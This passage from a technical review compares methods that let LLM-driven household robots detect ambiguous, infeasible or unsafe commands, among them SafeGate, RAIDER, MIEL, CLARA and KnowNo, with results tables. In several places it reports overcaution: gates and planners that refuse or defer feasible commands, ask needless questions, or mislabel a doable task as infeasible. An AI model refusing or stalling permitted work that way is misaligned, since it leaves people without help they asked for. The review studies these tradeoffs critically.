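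1. If there is a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent, reject the command. An example is throwing a knife at someone.
2. If nobody knows whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard, defer and ask the user.
3. If a hazard has no template, defer until someone adds one.
4. If a critical fact is missing, defer and ask for it.
5. If there may be a hazard of the highest severity but the model is unsure, defer and ask.
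6. Otherwise, authorize the command.

Suppose a robot is told to bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom, but not what the bottle contains. If the model marks the contents as a critical unknown and finds no other problem, the fourth rule applies and SafeGate asks the user about them. If the user says the bottle contains water, the model can repeat its analysis with that answer, and SafeGate will probably authorize the command. If it does, it turns the prevention conditions in the matching templates into a checklist for the plan and the robot's actions.

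The table compares SafeGate with the two single-prompt judges and two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands against safety constraints but can't defer. The figures are percentages.

| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8 | 0.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 51.8 | 0.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 12.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
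| SELP | 85.5 | 26.0 | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7 | 39.0 | – |

SafeGate runs on GPT-4o, so the first two rows compare the same model with and without the rules. The rules made it much more likely to authorize safe commands but much less likely to ask about ambiguous ones. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that SafeGate's deferrals need more work.

SafeGate also depends on the model to find the hazards. If the model misses one, the rules don't account for it, and the last rule authorizes the command. The researchers built both the benchmark and the first version of the template library, so SafeGate might do worse on commands from elsewhere. In a separate simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, but there were no safe tasks, so a gate that blocked everything would have done equally well.

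Another recent gate, described in *LEASH* (2026), scores each command for safety and allows it only if the score is above a threshold. It also examines the current image from every robot camera, so it could notice a hazard that a text description leaves out. But it can only allow or reject a command, so it would have to either reject the request for the bottle or let the robot deliver it without knowing what is inside.

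### When to ask about danger

A question is useful when the answer could show that the command is safe. If the robot asks what is in the bottle, "water" and "bleach" lead to different decisions. But no answer would make it safe to push a fork into a toaster that is on. Asking "Are you sure?" only invites the person to insist, so Derner's loss matrix assigns a loss of 2 to asking about an unsafe command and 0 to refusing it.

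The robot should therefore ask for a fact instead of permission, then check the command again after the user answers. SafeGate's fourth rule works this way. If the user replies "just do it", the contents of the bottle are still unknown, so the rule should still apply. The third rule is riskier because SafeGate asks the user to create the missing template, so the person who gave the dangerous command could decide which precautions are sufficient.

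Even asking a factual question works only if the person is honest and well informed. A person may say a plate is microwave-safe without having checked, so the robot should look for a mark on the plate if it can. Asking a visitor whether they are allowed to open the medicine cabinet is equally unreliable, so the robot should ask the owner instead.

Refusing has a drawback too. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. As with a partly feasible command, the robot can often decline one part and offer to do the rest. For example, it could say that it won't put a fork in the toaster but will toast the bread and take it out once the toaster is off.

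## Ambiguity that is visible in the scene but missing from its text description

Two blue mugs stand on a kitchen counter, one clean and one with dried coffee in it, and someone tells the robot to put the mug in the dishwasher. Anyone in the room would see both mugs and load the dirty one. A planner that reads only text relies on the scene description. If the description just says "mug", the planner will plan to pick up "mug", and the robot will take whichever mug its camera detects first.

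The planner's options change as the description improves:

| Scene description | What the planner can do |
|---|---|
| mug | Plan for "mug", with no sign that there is a choice |
| mug 1, mug 2 | Ask which mug, but not describe either one |
| mug 1 (blue, clean), mug 2 (blue, dirty) | Load mug 2 without asking |

More detail can also make a question unnecessary, as it does here. But if the command were "bring me my mug", the planner would have to ask even with the third description, which doesn't include who owns each mug.

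Checking whether the planner is uncertain can't reveal an ambiguity that the scene description leaves out. In Park and colleagues' example of picking a block, CLARA's sampled plans can differ only because the object list includes the blocks' colours. If the list contained only the word "block", the plans would all match and CLARA would class the command as clear. A more capable language model wouldn't fix this, since its input wouldn't show that there were other blocks.

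### How the description loses information

When software turns a camera image of two mugs into a list of objects, the list may include only one mug. The detector can miss a mug, or it can find both, but a program that keeps each name only once will merge them into one entry. The detector can also report one mug twice, in which case the planner may ask the user to choose between two mugs when there is only one.

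Even a list with the right number of objects may lack the details that distinguish them. Derner had this problem when writing commands that had to request items missing from the kitchen. A list that contains "tea" doesn't show whether a request for mint tea is feasible, so he gave every listed item a precise name, such as "plain black tea" or "long-grain brown rice". He could do this because he wrote the scenes himself, but a detector in a real kitchen might label the same packet "box".

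Software that does report details usually chooses them from a fixed set. When Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues tested their system, RAIDER, on real photographs, it identified an object's state by comparing its image with a prewritten list of labels. A system like this can't report that a mug is dirty unless "dirty" is on the list. RAIDER also describes positions using only eight relations between objects, including "inside", "on top of" and "to the left of". These can express "the mug to the left of the sink" but not "the mug at the back".

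A camera also shows only what is in front of it. There may be a third mug on a desk in another room, although a person standing at the counter probably doesn't mean that one.

The description can also leave out what the person is doing. If someone points at a mug, or just looks at it, and says "bring me that", the transcript includes the word "that" but not the pointing or the gaze. The command was clear to everyone in the room and became ambiguous only when the software reduced it to text, so a robot that asks "which one?" will seem inattentive.

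### When the list leaves out an object

An incomplete scene description can also make a feasible command look infeasible. Suppose someone asks for the scissors, which are in a closed drawer. The description doesn't include them, so a planner that treats it as complete will refuse.

CLARA makes a different mistake with unseen objects. In the saltshaker trial, it asked the user where the object was. Asking is less harmful than refusing, but it makes the user do the robot's work.

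An engineer can tell the planner how to interpret an object's absence from the list. The strictest rule, called a closed-world assumption, is that anything not on the list doesn't exist. Derner applies this rule to the factory arm and the delivery robot, but his kitchen scenes are only partly closed. If a command mentions a whisk that isn't on the kitchen list, the planner should assume there is one.

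Derner tested the strict statement on 198 smart-home navigation commands from TRUST-NAV, running his gate, CATWAY, first with the original scene description and then with the statement added. The addition changed the average loss per command by at most 0.056 in each of the six model set-ups. On Derner's scale, a needless question adds 1 to the loss and an attempt at an infeasible command adds 3, so the largest change equals about 11 needless questions, or four attempts at infeasible commands, across the whole set. This is small in absolute terms but nearly half the gate's average loss on these commands, which was 0.12.

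This result doesn't show that the statement hardly matters. The scene description already listed every object on the map, so the models may have treated the list as complete even without the statement. Only 40 of the original 206 commands name an object that isn't there, and the statement matters most for those. In an average, fewer attempts at infeasible commands could also be offset by more refusals of clear ones.

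The test also used a complete list, which is rarely possible in a home. Stating what the list covers would be safer there, for example that it includes everything on the counter but nothing inside the cupboards. The planner could then rule out a second mug on the counter without ruling out scissors in a drawer.

### Tools that check the scene

A planner can look up the facts it needs instead of relying on a fixed description. In Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues' RAIDER, the language model GPT-4o receives a command, a list of the objects in view and a set of tools. Each tool is a small program that returns one kind of fact, such as an object's state or its distance from the robot.

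The model first tries to match the command's words to particular objects. If the command is to pick up the dirty mug, the model can check the state of each mug and find that only one is dirty. It then writes questions about anything that might prevent the action, such as whether another object is in the way, and uses the tools to answer them. Finally, it reports that the command is ambiguous, infeasible or has no problem, with a short explanation. This takes 4.5 seconds on average.

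A model can also make up a tool's output. A separate program therefore warns the model if, for example, it gives its conclusion before the tools have returned their results. The program issued warnings in 5.3 percent of test cases, and the model corrected itself in 86.8 percent of those.

Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues tested RAIDER on 260 single-action commands in a simulated home, with 1 to 24 objects in view. They compared it with GPT-4o, which was given a text description of the whole scene, and with LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. They also tested a version of RAIDER in which LLaVA-NeXT answered the questions instead of its tools. The table gives the percentage of commands for which each method correctly identified and explained the problem, or correctly found none.

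| Method | Several objects match | Object not present | No problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDER | 100 | 90.9 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4o with full text description | 83.3 | 63.6 | 66.7 |
| RAIDER with LLaVA-NeXT as its tools | 66.7 | 77.3 | 38.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT alone | 8.3 | 36.4 | 69.2 |

RAIDER's perfect score on ambiguity depends on perfect perception, because its tools took their answers from the simulator's own records. The third row gives some idea of what happens when those answers can be wrong. With the same language model and procedure, the system got fewer than four in ten problem-free commands right. A robot like that would probably bother its user with many problems that don't exist. A newer model than LLaVA-NeXT should do better, but a real robot's tools would still make some mistakes.

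Giving the model a full text description of the scene worked less well than RAIDER, even though the description listed the objects. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues think irrelevant details distract the model. RAIDER's procedure also accounts for some of the difference. Removing the step in which the model writes questions reduced the share of correct explanations by 17.5 percentage points, even though the model still had its tools. When RAIDER failed, the most common reason was that it hadn't made a necessary check. The model therefore needs a prompt to look for problems as well as the tools to find them.

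In these tests, "not present" means absent from the current view, so RAIDER would report a task as unfeasible if it needed scissors that were in a closed drawer. A second prompt then has the model plan a response. In that prompt's examples, the robot asks a person where a missing object is, then fetches it. With RAIDER's explanation, this step produced a valid plan for 94.7 percent of the missing objects, compared with 15.8 percent with only a description of the scene. Asking avoids a needless refusal, but the robot, like CLARA, asks before looking in any drawers.

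Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues also had a real robot deliver medicine to a patient, with RAIDER checking each action before the robot performed it. After the robot approached the counter, RAIDER detected several medicines there and asked which one to take. It then determined that the right one was out of reach and asked a person to move it closer. This was a single demonstration, but it shows that some ambiguities become visible only after the robot has moved.

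### Pointing at things the robot can't see

Pointing helps only if the robot can see the person, who may be behind it or in another part of the room. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa et al., 2025) describes a system called MIEL that handles this case. The robot first builds a map of the home with the position, label and appearance of each object. When someone speaks, it uses a set of microphones to estimate the direction of the voice, and turns towards the person if they are out of view. It then locates their eyes and wrists and treats the line from eye to wrist as the direction of pointing.

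MIEL calculates three probabilities for every object on the map:

- how well the object's label and appearance match the words of the command
- how well its position fits the word for "this" or "that"
- how close it is to the line of pointing

The second probability relies on Japanese having separate words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both. English has only "this" and "that", which would provide less information.

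The system multiplies the three probabilities. Suppose there are two mugs, and the words fit both equally well (0.5 each). The word "that" slightly favours the first mug (0.6 against 0.4), and the pointing strongly favours it (0.9 against 0.1). With these invented numbers, the products are 0.27 for the first mug and 0.02 for the second, so the first is about 13 times as likely and the robot has little reason to ask. If the pointing were midway between the mugs, the products would be 0.15 and 0.10, and it would be sensible for the robot to ask.

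MIEL leaves this decision to GPT-4o instead of using a fixed threshold. GPT-4o receives the five most likely objects, with their pictures and probabilities, and either names one or asks the user a question. The system allows only one question. If the answer doesn't make clear which object the user means, the robot takes the one with the highest probability, so it may still be guessing after the user has answered.

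In a real environment, MIEL did about 1.3 times as well as methods that neither used microphones nor asked a question when the robot could see the user at the start, and 2.0 times as well when it couldn't. The larger gain makes sense because a robot that never turns towards a user it can't see gets no information from their pointing. These ratios don't show how reliable the system is, since a doubling could be from 20 to 40 percent or from 45 to 90. They also combine the benefits of turning towards the user and asking a question. The robot's map could also cause errors, because somebody may have moved an object since the robot last saw it.

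### Giving the model a picture

A vision-language model takes an image of the scene as input, so nobody has to decide in advance which details to write down. *Assessment of the Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Valentine and Wollowski, 2025) tested five such models on 20 pictures of simulated rooms and 229 commands, each with one to three ambiguities. The models had to find the unclear phrases and use the picture to replace them with clear ones. For example, "the small blue appliance on the counter" should become "the toaster".

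GPT-4o resolved 82 percent of the ambiguities, Gemini 1.5 Flash 75 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 69 percent. LLaVA 1.5 and Llama 3.2, two smaller models that anyone can download, resolved 60 and 45 percent. These models are now old, so current ones would probably score higher.

The commands mostly test whether a model can use the picture to work out which object is meant, which is a different skill from noticing a second mug. If there is only one small blue appliance on the counter, the command is clear to anyone who can see it, so the robot should not ask. A high score therefore shows that a model can often avoid needless questions, but not that it asks when a question is necessary.

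Some of the scoring may reward guessing. Valentine and Wollowski discuss a command to grab "the smaller green bottle" when two green bottles are about the same size. They suggest that an ideal answer might specify the bottle next to the sink. That answer is precise, but the picture doesn't show which bottle the person wanted, so a robot that acted on it would be choosing one bottle without flagging the ambiguity.

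The test also had no clear commands, so it can't measure how often the models would find ambiguities that weren't there. Valentine and Wollowski did notice models doing this, particularly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to mark ordinary phrases such as "pick up" as ambiguous.

The instructions probably also matter a lot. Valentine and Wollowski told the models to look for unclear phrases. The newer models in Yeke and colleagues' test were told to complete the task, and they hardly ever asked for clarification when several objects matched. A model may be able to see both mugs and still not mention the second one unless it is told to check.

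Pictures can also be harder to use than a good description. This is probably part of why GPT-4o did so much worse in Ramrakhya and colleagues' simulated home when it had only the robot's camera instead of a text description. The description covered the whole home, while the camera showed one view at a time.

### When to look and when to ask

The robot should look when the missing fact is about the room, such as which mug is dirty or whether there are scissors in the drawer. Looking can include turning towards the person to see where they are pointing. It should ask when the missing fact is about what the person wants and nothing they have said or done reveals it. For example, if two clean blue mugs are on the counter, the camera won't show which one is the person's favourite.

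A robot can often ask a better question if it looks at the scene first. "Do you want the mug by the sink or the one on the table?" is easier to answer than "Which mug?", and the person may not have known that there were two.

A search can take too long, though. If the scissors aren't in the two most likely drawers, the robot should ask where they are instead of searching the whole house, because the person may well know and can answer in a few seconds. It should also ask before searching somewhere private, such as a bedside drawer.

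Image input reduces the information lost between the camera and the planner, but it doesn't show what is behind a cupboard door or ensure that the model counts the mugs. Before acting, a robot with a camera still needs to list every object that matches the command and check whether the differences between them matter.

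## Detecting unclear commands from the model's own answers

Even if a scene description lists two mugs on the counter, the planner may not detect that "the mug" could mean either one. A gate can prompt the language model to state whether it is certain, or what information it still needs. The gate can also have the model plan the same command several times and measure how much the plans differ. Both approaches work with models that return only text.

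### Asking for a label

Ivanova and colleagues tested a simple check they call Binary, in which the model sees a few worked examples, proposes its most likely action and then labels that action "certain" or "uncertain". They ran it on AmbiK's matched pairs and measured how often it showed more uncertainty about the ambiguous command than about the clear one. It did so for 3 percent of pairs with GPT-4, 4 percent with GPT-3.5, 17 percent with Llama 2 7B and none with Llama 3 8B. The figures for LofreeCP, which samples several answers and takes into account how often each one appears, were 20, 28, 3 and 44 percent with the same models.

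A competent robot should carry out more than half of AmbiK's ambiguous commands without asking, so these low figures don't entirely reflect failure. The measure also does not account for pairs in which a method was more uncertain about the clear command than about the ambiguous one, so random variation could explain part of LofreeCP's lead.

Park and colleagues had models sort SaGC's commands directly into clear, ambiguous and infeasible, using a modified version of an earlier method called CLAM. InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for GPT-3.5 and 36 percent for a small LLaMA model. Labeling every command infeasible would have been right about 37 percent of the time.

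### Listing what is missing

Some methods have the model list the missing information, because the user can't tell from a label what the robot needs to know. In Hori and colleagues' active-questioning method, GPT-4 keeps asking about gaps in its draft plan until it finds none, which took about two rounds on average. The user can decline to answer a question.

Hori and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a detailed command for scrambled eggs and compared the resulting plan with the loop's plan, which left out the number of eggs, the heat and the seasoning. They consider these details useful but not essential. That may be true of the seasoning, but without the number of eggs, a person who wanted two could get one.

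A more serious problem is that GPT-4 looks for gaps in its draft plan rather than in the command. If the draft has the robot pick up the white mug, nothing is missing from the plan, even though the person may have meant the blue one. Similarly, when the command was to cut carrots, GPT-4 sometimes planned a whole salad without checking with the user. Such a plan can be complete and still be wrong. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026), which is about ambiguous questions in general, warns that rewriting an input or generating answers to it can select one interpretation and remove the ambiguity before anyone has measured it. Asking the model to list the possible readings before it drafts a plan would avoid this.

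In *Training Multi-Modal LLMs through Dialogue Planning for HRI* (Hromei, Borazio and colleagues, 2025), the model lists the kinds of information it still needs before it replies to a command. It receives a picture of a simulated world of coloured blocks, similar to Minecraft, and a command such as "Add some blocks above the easternmost purple column". For this command the list, called a dialogue plan, contains number, colour, arrangement, direction and confirmation, so the model first asks how many blocks to add. After each answer it writes the list again, so it can drop anything the user has settled. When only confirmation remains, it summarizes the command so that the user can correct it before the robot acts.

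Hromei and colleagues trained two models that accept images, LLaVA and MiniCPM, on 908 human-written dialogues. They then scored how similar MiniCPM's questions were in meaning to those in the test dialogues, with 1 meaning identical. MiniCPM scored 0.55 without training, 0.77 after training on the dialogues alone and 0.84 after training on the dialogues and the plans. Two people also tried the trained system in 40 conversations and rated how relevant its contributions were. The average rating was 3.13 out of 5 without plans and 4.25 with them, and the conversations shortened slightly, from 12.5 turns to 11.6.

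The plans were fairly accurate. About a tenth of the items MiniCPM listed were wrong, and it missed about a tenth of those it should have listed. But the task is easier than a household robot's, because the model chooses from a short, fixed list of categories that suits a world of blocks. A question like "Whose mug is it?" would need a new category, and the researchers acknowledge that predefined categories may not suit every setting.

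Training can also produce a detector that works only in familiar situations. In Park and colleagues' experiments, BERT needed about 500 labelled commands to match their own untrained method (72 percent accuracy versus 71), but it did no better than guessing on a type of robot it hadn't seen. The dialogue plans did help with transfer between languages. When Hromei and colleagues trained MiniCPM in English and tested it in Italian, the plans raised the similarity of its questions from 0.66 to 0.74. But the blocks and categories were the same in both languages, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would do in a kitchen.

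### How CLARA measures disagreement

CLARA, Park and colleagues' method, doesn't ask the model whether it is certain. It decides what to do with a command in five steps:

1. It has the language model choose the robot's next action 15 times, varying the worked examples and the order of the objects. It also adds a phrase to the prompt telling the model to consider the ambiguity of the goal.
2. It removes the fixed part of each answer, such as "pick", which leaves the chosen object or person, then averages the distances in meaning between these words.
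3. If the average is below a threshold, the robot acts.
4. If the average is above the threshold, CLARA runs its yes/no check on whether the robot can do the task. If the answer is no, it classes the command as infeasible.
5. If the answer is yes, it has the model explain what is uncertain and write a question for the user. It adds the user's reply to the prompt and starts again.

In the example of the yellow, red and blue blocks, the distances between the three answers are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3. Their average is 6.5 ÷ 3, or about 2.17, which Park and colleagues give as 2.1. The intended calculation is:

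uncertainty = sum of the distances between all pairs of answers ÷ number of pairs

Three answers form 3 pairs, and fifteen form 105. The formula printed in the paper inverts one factor, so it gives the wrong result. For the blocks, it counts each pair in both directions, which makes the sum 13, and then multiplies by 6 when it should divide by 6, giving 78.

Some actions involve more than one choice, such as which drink to hand over and to whom. CLARA calculates the average distance between answers for each choice and then takes the mean of those averages, which can hide uncertainty about one of the choices. If all 15 answers name the same can but differ about the person, with an average distance of 2, the combined score is only 1, even though it is unclear who should get the can.

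The threshold is the 80th percentile of the scores for known clear commands, so about one in five of those commands scores above it. The yes/no check can only class these commands as ambiguous or infeasible, so the robot will ask a needless question or refuse. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors, but CLARA would also mistake more ambiguous commands for clear ones. CLARA already treated "Cook something delicious for me", which SaGC labels ambiguous, as clear because it scored 1.22, below the cooking robot's threshold of 1.24.

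The last two steps can also go wrong. When someone told the massage robot to give a massage in the kitchen, the model replied that this was not among the robot's actions, and CLARA classified the command as infeasible. The robot could give massages, and the command only left out who wanted one. Given the command "Give someone something to drink", the model asked which person but not which drink. A dialogue plan like Hromei and colleagues' would have kept both the person and the drink on its list.

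### CLARA's results

Park and colleagues tested CLARA in 2023 with models that are now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. On SaGC with InstructGPT, CLARA did about as well without token probabilities as a method that used them (AUROC of 0.870 against 0.867). It was much better than the modified CLAM at sorting commands into the three classes (0.710 against 0.532).

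In a test on a real robot arm, CLARA with InstructGPT classified 16 of 18 commands correctly (89 percent), and the best alternative classified 13. With so few commands, CLARA's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 65 to 99 percent.

The researchers also tested the methods on a simulated tabletop where a robot moved blocks and could ask one question per command. The table below gives the percentage of clear commands and of ambiguous commands that each method asked about. The first row is a version of Inner Monologue, which puts example questions in the prompt.

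| Method | GPT-3.5, clear | GPT-3.5, ambiguous | InstructGPT, clear | InstructGPT, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 46 | 81 | 88 | 88 |
| Direct label (modified CLAM) | 81 | 81 | 37 | 44 |
| CLARA | 32 | 50 | 27 | 72 |

With InstructGPT, CLARA was the only method that asked much more often about ambiguous commands than about clear ones. With GPT-3.5, including examples in the prompt separated the two better than CLARA did. With LLaMA, CLARA questioned 39 percent of the clear commands and 35 percent of the ambiguous ones, so its questions were almost unrelated to ambiguity. How well disagreement among a model's answers reveals ambiguity evidently depends on the model.

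When CLARA did ask for clarification, the answers helped the robot carry out ambiguous commands. With InstructGPT, the robot's success rate on these commands rose from 17 to 56 percent after the question, while its success rate on clear commands barely changed.

CLARA's AUROC on the simulated table fell from 0.864 to 0.762 when the examples and the order of the objects in the prompt stayed the same. This suggests that a model may keep giving much the same answer unless the prompt changes.

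CLARA also repeats its sampling at every step of a plan. In the simulated home, putting a saltshaker in a drawer took 13 steps, which would require 195 generations at 15 per step.

### Does disagreement mean ambiguity?

CLARA relies on the assumption that a model's answers will vary if a command is unclear and stay the same if it is clear. However, a model can repeat the same answer to an unclear command or give different answers to a clear one.

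Suppose two mugs are on the counter and the model picks the white one in 14 of 15 samples. Only 14 of the 105 pairs of answers then differ. If the distance between the two mugs' names is 2.5, the score is 2.5 × 14 ÷ 105, or about 0.33, far below the cooking robot's threshold of 1.24, so the robot would fetch the white mug without asking. Shuffling the list helps if the model tends to pick the first mug listed, but it can't remove a bias toward white mugs. Newer models may vary even less. When Derner had models from 2026 classify household commands ten times each, all ten answers agreed for 74 to 98 percent of the commands, depending on the model and its settings, although these answers were labels, not plans.

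Even if the samples split almost equally between two objects, the robot may not ask which one the person meant, because CLARA's score depends on how different the words are. Suppose eight samples pick one block and seven pick another, so that 56 of the 105 pairs differ. If the blocks are yellow and red, whose names are 2.5 apart in Park and colleagues' example, the score is 1.33. If they are yellow and blue, whose names are 1.7 apart, the score is 0.91. With a threshold of 1.24, the robot would ask about yellow and red but not about yellow and blue, although the command is equally ambiguous in both cases. It would be better to count how often the samples pick different objects and ignore how similar the names are.

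Samples can also disagree when the command is clear. One of SaGC's clear examples is "cook a meal with apple and bread". The robot can pick up either item first, so the samples may split between "apple" and "bread". If those words were 2.5 apart, an eight-to-seven split would again score 1.33, and CLARA would count a harmless choice of order as uncertainty about the command.

The saltshaker trials, where the threshold was 1.5, show a similar problem with real scores. The command to put "something" in the drawer scored 1.55, just enough for CLARA to ask what the user meant. After the user named the saltshaker, the score rose to 2.14 because the model had no information about where the saltshaker was. The model's answers varied more about where to look than they had for an obviously ambiguous command.

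### Recent tests of the assumption

The most direct recent test uses questions and answers instead of robots. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three related questions for *Why Don't You Know?*. The first question in each set has one correct answer. The second has several acceptable answers, for example "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". For the third, the researchers removed a key detail, so nobody can answer without asking what the question means. For a robot, the second kind is like a request for any plate, and the third is like "bring me the mug" when there are two mugs.

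They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. To score a measure, they discarded the answers it rated most uncertain and checked how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the measure ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than discarding them at random. The table gives average scores for three of the measures. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and also uses their probabilities.

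| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Goloburda and colleagues found that all 16 uncertainty measures did worse when questions had several correct answers or were ambiguous. They also found that these two conditions cause opposite errors. A model can look uncertain when it is only choosing among several good answers, and it can look certain about an ambiguous question when it has settled on one reading. Asking the model for its confidence doesn't solve the problem, since stated confidence had the largest drop in performance when there were several correct answers.

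The scores show how well each measure picks out bad answers, including guesses at what an ambiguous question means, so they only partly test whether the measures detect ambiguity. The researchers counted a request for clarification as a correct response to an ambiguous question, so a good measure was supposed to rate that response as certain.

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) presents contrary evidence. Its method, ShaQ, tends to give ambiguous questions higher uncertainty scores than unambiguous ones across several models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, although the size of the gap varies. Disagreement between answers may therefore help detect ambiguity if the method measures it carefully. But a gate that decides whether a robot should act must judge each command individually, and some ambiguous questions could still get low scores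 despite the overall tendency.

The exact proportions in a set of samples may also be unreliable. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that language models have more trouble learning probabilities accurately when many different next tokens are plausible. They support this with a theoretical analysis, tests on artificial tasks and similar patterns in models trained on real data. They use "ambiguity" to mean a range of possible next tokens, not an unclear command, but an unclear command is likely to produce such a range. So if nine of 15 plans use the white mug, that doesn't mean 60 percent of people would have meant the white one.

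Disagreement between plans is still useful if the gate checks how they differ. It should compare their results, so that picking up the apple before the bread doesn't count as a difference. If the plans end with different mugs, the gate can check whether the person is likely to care which one they get. Agreement is harder to interpret, because 15 identical plans may reflect a clear command or the same guess made 15 times. To tell these apart, the gate needs evidence from outside the samples, such as a count of the mugs in the scene description.

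## Conformal prediction: asking when more than one action stays plausible

An engineer can also use a few hundred commands with known right actions to see how much probability the model usually gives the right action. The robot can then ask a question whenever more than one action reaches that level. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the level so that the actions that reach it include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. KnowNo, a system built by Ren and colleagues, uses this method to decide when a robot should ask for help.

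### How KnowNo sets its cut-off

KnowNo starts from the model's probabilities for four possible next steps and a fifth option for anything not listed. It then uses labelled commands, called the calibration set, to decide which options to keep:

1. An engineer collects commands from the setting where the robot will work, and a person marks the correct option for each.
2. For each command, the engineer subtracts the probability of the correct option from 1. The resulting score is high when the model gave the right action little chance.
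3. The engineer sorts the scores and picks one near the top. Its position depends on how many errors are acceptable.
4. For a new command, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the chosen score. These options form the prediction set.
5. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose there are 19 calibration commands and the error target is 10 percent. The position is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the engineer takes the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.18. Someone now says "bring me the mug", and the model gives the white mug 0.55 and the blue mug 0.37. Both pass, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.08, only the white mug would pass and the robot would fetch it. (All these numbers are invented.)

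The 18th score is the right one because the score of a new command from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, its own and the 19 from calibration. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th. When it is no higher, the correct option has a probability of at least 0.18, so it is in the set. This reasoning doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate.

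When the robot asks, the person chooses from the options in the set. If the right answer is the "not listed" option, they tell the robot what to do. If the right answer isn't in the set, they stop the robot.

A robot that is right 90 percent of the time at each of three independent steps completes only 73 percent of tasks. KnowNo therefore scores a whole task by the step whose correct action had the lowest probability. If the correct actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The robot then uses one cut-off for every step, and the target applies to the whole task.

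### What the guarantee promises

In its basic form, the guarantee is:

P(the prediction set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the error target, 0.1 in the example. The probability is an average over the commands the engineer collects and the command that comes next. An engineer who keeps using one calibration set could be unlucky. With 19 commands, about one calibration set in a hundred would give the robot a true rate below 70 percent.

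KnowNo allows for this by using 400 calibration commands and setting the cut-off for about 89 percent when the target is 85 percent. This guarantees that, with 99 percent probability over the choice of calibration commands, the robot completes at least the target share of new tasks from the same source. The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is complete, the person answers the robot's questions correctly, and the robot can carry out the action it chooses.

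The guarantee holds on average across commands, not for each one. Suppose a person gives 100 commands, of which 80 are clear and 20 could refer to either of two mugs. A robot that gets every clear command right and guesses on the other 20 will be right about 90 times, so it meets a 90 percent target without asking anything. A robot can therefore satisfy the guarantee while guessing on every ambiguous command, as long as such commands are rare enough. An engineer could avoid this by calibrating on ambiguous commands alone, but that would probably lower the cut-off and make the robot ask more often about clear commands too.

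The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a new kind of home, because the argument about ranks works only if the new command comes from the same source as the calibration commands. If an engineer calibrates a robot in an office kitchen with a few soft drinks and sells it to a family with thirty mugs, the robot could fail much more often than the target allows. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration commands from the people in its home. The researchers labelled 400 one-step commands in about an hour and a half, but a family that gave ten commands a day would need 40 days to produce that many.

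The coverage guarantee also doesn't ensure that a question was warranted. A prediction set can contain two options either because the command has two reasonable readings or because the model is bad at the task. A robot that listed all five options for every command would always have the correct one in its set, but it would ask about every command. Ren and colleagues note that the sets are as small as possible on average if the model's probabilities are the true ones, but that isn't guaranteed.

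If a command has several acceptable answers, the set needs to contain at least one of them. In one example, the command is "bring me something to drink" and the counter has a bottled tea, a RedBull and a Pepsi, all of which count as correct. KnowNo's set contained only the tea, so the robot would bring it without asking. That is reasonable for an open request, but it means that whoever labels the calibration commands decides which choices the robot may make by itself.

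### KnowNo's results

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls, using Google's PaLM 2 and a target of 85 percent. The robot asked about 18 percent of commands with unusual names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, which most people would understand. It asked about 69 percent of commands with a vague position, such as "next to", and 79 percent of those with a vague number, such as "a few blocks". How often it asked evidently depended on how unclear the commands were. KnowNo also came closer to the target than the methods they compared it with.

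In an office kitchen, a mobile robot received clear, ambiguous and potentially unsafe commands. KnowNo chose the right plan for 87 percent of them and asked for help with 67 percent. A simpler method, which adds up the model's own probabilities, needed help with about 81 percent to reach the same success rate. A robot that never asked chose the right plan 62 percent of the time, so KnowNo asked nearly three questions for each additional correct plan. With KnowNo, the robot completed 76 percent of the tasks, mainly because its physical actions failed about 14 percent of the time.

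When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, the success rate stayed at 87 percent but the help rate rose to 86 percent. Conformal prediction compensated for the worse model by having the robot ask more questions, as intended. A success rate near the target is therefore poor evidence that the model recognizes which commands are ambiguous.

### LAP: removing impossible and unsafe options

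Improving the probabilities before applying the cut-off can reduce needless questions. LAP (Mullen and Manocha, 2024, *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*) multiplies each option's probability by a feasibility score. SayCan does something similar, but its score comes from a trained network, while LAP uses two simple checks. The first gives an option 1 if every object it names is on the scene description's list and 0 if not. The second asks the language model whether the action is "possible and safe" and uses the probability that it answers "True".

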